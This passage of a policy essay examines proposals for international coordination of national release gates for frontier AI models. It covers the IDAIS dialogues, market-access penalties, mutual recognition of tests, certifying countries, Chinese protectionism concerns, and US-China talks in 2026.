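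Such a model may arrive soon. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If an American authority refused a model for a year, the same ability might be public after about six months. It could take somewhat longer, because foreign developers can't train on an unreleased model's answers.

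The same figures show why a state with strict testing fears falling behind. If reviews held back every American closed model for two months while Chinese developers published theirs at once, the gap would shrink to between two and five months. American companies would still have the stronger models internally, but they would lose sales, and their customers would lose part of their head start. Each government can therefore refuse to adopt a gate first, even if it wants both countries to have one.

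A gate in only one country is still of some use, since defenders can repair a lot of software in five months. A country with a large market can also set terms for foreign developers, as the European Union does by applying its AI Act to models sold in Europe wherever they were trained. The scientists had the more ambitious aim of making other countries adopt their own gates.

### Market access as the penalty

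The IDAIS signatories in Beijing proposed that domestic regulators first adopt "globally aligned requirements" that prevent AI systems from crossing the red lines. An international audit would then determine whether each country's regulations meet the global standards, and only countries that pass would get access to global markets. The signatories also wanted multilateral institutions with enforcement mechanisms.

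The audit would examine a country's rules rather than its models. A careful developer in a country with no AI law would therefore be shut out along with the careless ones there, whereas under the European approach it could still sell its model by meeting the European rules. This is harsh on the careful developer, but it gives that developer a reason to lobby for a law at home.

The signatories seem too optimistic in thinking that these conditions would effectively prevent anyone from developing or deploying systems that breach the red lines. Suppose a country's AI companies earn $100 billion a year. If the country stayed outside, they would lose $20 billion of that in markets closed to them. If it joined, strict rules would cost them $30 billion in delays and lost products, so the country does better by staying outside. A small country whose companies earn most of their money abroad would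 probably join. The threat of losing foreign markets is therefore weakest against countries with large home markets, including the United States and China. It also has little effect on a developer that gives its model away, unless the developer sells related services abroad.

The signatories didn't say what they meant by "global markets" or who would conduct the audit. A ban on exporting chatbots would be a modest penalty, but a ban on all exports would be so severe that other governments might not dare to impose it.

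### Accepting another country's tests

Six months later in Venice, the IDAIS signatories proposed an international body to coordinate national AI safety authorities. It would begin by ensuring that states adopt a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure and tripwires. Over time it could set standards and commit to ways of verifying that countries follow them. The Venice text still lists restricting market access as one example of a possible penalty. The signatories gave the body no role in approving individual models.

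They expected national rules to differ and asked states to work towards "mutual recognition and commensurability". Commensurability means that officials can compare results. If testers in one country spend 500 hours attacking a model and testers in another spend 50, their reports of "no successful attack" are not directly comparable. Mutual recognition goes further. One country accepts another's approval without repeating the work, so a developer that wants to sell in ten countries would need one review instead of ten.

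The saving comes with a higher risk that a dangerous model is released. Suppose each of ten authorities wrongly approves 5% of dangerous models, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that can apply to all ten, and needs only one approval, has about a 40% chance of getting a dangerous model through. The countries could agree that a refusal by one authority counts everywhere, but then each government could keep the others' products off the market. A milder rule would require developers to disclose every earlier refusal, so the next authority at least knows what to look for.

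Recognition also requires a way to check what happened abroad. The Venice signatories called for methods that let states verify a developer's test results and safeguards, and eventually other states' declarations of large training runs. They mentioned independent audits, software that keeps audit trails, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

A simple version might use a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's file. Changing even one parameter changes the code. If trusted hardware reports the fingerprint of the model a company is running, a foreign authority can compare it with the fingerprint of the model its counterpart tested, without seeing the parameters. A match shows that the company is using the tested model, but not that the test was any good or that the company has no second model in another data centre. To find undeclared models, inspectors would have to account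 for the chips.

The London signatories asked for less, proposing no international audit, market penalty or mutual recognition. In the text from Tsinghua AIR, they give leading AI jurisdictions, especially the United States and China, a "particular responsibility for coordination". They call cross-border arrangements essential for sharing information about AI-enabled cyber threats, and want countries to coordinate on screening orders for synthetic DNA. They leave unclear whether American and Chinese officials would use the same cyber thresholds.

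Their narrower plan better suits the interests of Washington and Beijing. Both have reason to fear the non-state attackers it targets, and neither has to let the other judge its laws. But a dangerous model could still pass in whichever country had the looser threshold.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

The fullest design for linking national gates comes from *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which slightly predates the dialogues. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions. Two of its twelve authors worked at Microsoft. The plan excludes military AI, which the authors thought would be much harder to govern.

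The organisation would set minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. Those regulators would license and inspect companies, though a small state without the staff could ask the organisation to do the monitoring.

The authors sketched one possible standard with three kinds of licence. The first would cover developing and deploying models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the present European threshold. The second would cover the companies that train these models. The third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies or for unlicensed projects. At the chip speed used earlier, 1,000 chips would take 29 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the limits on models and data centres are roughly consistent.

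Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from a country that failed certification. The ban could cover a car designed with an uncertified model as well as the model itself. Certified countries could also stop selling that country advanced chips and other inputs. In the stricter version, a country has to write these bans into its own law to be certified. This addresses a common weakness of international agreements, in which each member hopes another will bear the cost of punishing a violator. The bans would apply automatically, and a government would have to change its law to avoid imposing them.

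Other industries already work this way. The Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if the country's oversight falls short of international standards, and China recognises foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet those standards. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the task force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This is decent evidence that outside pressure changes laws, but weaker evidence that the laws work, because, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can measure money laundering well.

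They acknowledged where the scheme might fail. The great powers broadly share interests in aviation and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but they compete in AI, and some might use an inspection to learn a rival's secrets. Having national regulators inspect their own companies reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If an American company discovered how to train a model with a tenth of the usual computation, the organisation would need to know so that it could lower its thresholds, but telling it could alert competitors and hostile governments. The authors suggested that a country could sometimes recommend a new standard without giving the technical reasons, though other countries might well refuse to follow it.

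Software is also hard to stop at a border. Customs officers can hold a shipment of chips, but they can't easily tell whether a foreign engineer used an uncertified model to design a brake. If one or a few key markets left, others might follow, because each departure shrinks the penalty for staying out. Trade law looks like a smaller obstacle. The authors argue that its exceptions for safety and national security would allow such bans if countries didn't use them for arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism.

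Another difficulty is that the plan presumed the leading AI states would probably introduce licensing, or something close to it, within a few years. Since 2023, neither the United States nor the European Union has introduced such a system for frontier models, and China's filing rules mostly screen for other dangers. None of the three would be certified today under the sketch's standard. An organisation founded now would have to start with easier requirements, perhaps compulsory testing and incident reports, or with a small club of willing countries. A club could move faster and share secrets more freely, but one without China would leave out the country that produces the best open-weight models.

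### Whose standard it would be

China might also suspect that a safety certificate was really a trade barrier. Dong, who works at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued in August 2026 that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy". In Dong's account, American institutions write most of the standards for American products, and the selective release of Anthropic's Mythos followed geopolitical camps more closely than the safety records of the organisations that wanted access.

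Dong accepts that frontier models pose real cyber, biological and chemical risks. The objection is that the language used to describe those risks can also justify shutting out a competitor. Certification would make this more of a concern, because whoever wrote the standard could use it to close markets. A strict rule on open-weight releases, for example, might be justified on safety grounds and still hurt Chinese developers most. It would also hurt Chinese diplomacy, since Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

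The American government's harshest action against a frontier model in 2026, the June export controls, hit an American company. This only partly answers the objection about protectionism, because a government that is hard on its own companies can still be harder on foreign ones.

The dialogues' signatories have not replied to Dong, but their texts suggest a reply. Chinese scientists helped write the Venice demand for safety cases, so the idea is not purely American. The Beijing signatories wanted an international audit, so that no single country would decide the result. The Venice signatories wanted a wide range of governments and philanthropists to fund verification research, and they wanted international teams to test the methods. A country could then run its own kind of gate and have others recognise it.

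This reply has merit, but it would satisfy Dong only if Chinese experts had a real share in choosing the tests and the auditors, which neither text guarantees. Dong's own remedy, which is very close to Venice's, is independent, continuous verification that rivals design together, using records that outsiders can check without seeing a model's parameters. Dong also thinks governments should build these tools before they trust each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with satellites and seismic monitors. Dong disagrees mostly with American practice, and much less with the scientists.

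### How far governments have moved

State evaluators have made some progress on comparing tests. Their network, founded in 2024, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on good practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's abilities and make results comparable. It is a start on the commensurability sought at Venice, but it doesn't oblige members to accept each other's results, and China is not in the network.

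Britain and Canada went a little further in October, when they agreed to share information about frontier risks and to explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). Two institutes that test a model together might find it easier to rely on each other later, though the announcement does not commit them to doing so.

Even close allies can lose access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the British institute would not get to test the companies' new models. On 12 October, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed a Telegraph story that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with the institute before release, then reversed the decision. A month later the institute was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. If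 Britain had made release conditional on such tests, it would have had to either approve models it hadn't examined or refuse products that Americans could already buy.

Progress between the United States and China has been in communication. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York, and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for incidents. The fact sheet uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026),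 in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

Such a channel could still help national gates. If American testers refused a model because it could break into hardened networks, they could warn Beijing that open-weight models might have the same ability in four to seven months. Chinese officials would then have time to test their own developers' models before anyone published them. This would work only if the governments treated a refusal as an incident, and nothing they have announced commits them to doing so.

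Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement also concerns military use of AI, which is a separate matter from a release gate for commercial models.

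None of the announced outcomes from Washington or Shenzhen requires either country to accept the other's tests, adopt a common standard or make market access depend on meeting one.

China's public position is closer to the scientists' idea of an international body. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi calling in July for "a consensus-based global governance framework" and the foreign ministry in 2023 supporting talks at the United Nations on an institution to govern AI. MIRI, an American research institute that wants international limits on AI, collected the statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the selection is favourable. China does not offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese models in any of them.

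Chips may be the hardest part of any bargain. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, uncertified countries would lose access to advanced chips, but the United States already restricts China's supply, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs among the strains on relations after Shenzhen. Certification would also be necessary for such exports but probably not sufficient, so China could adopt the standards, pass the audit and still get no chips. Unless the United States is willing to negotiate over its export controls, the threat carries much less weight, and the plan offers China little in return for complying.
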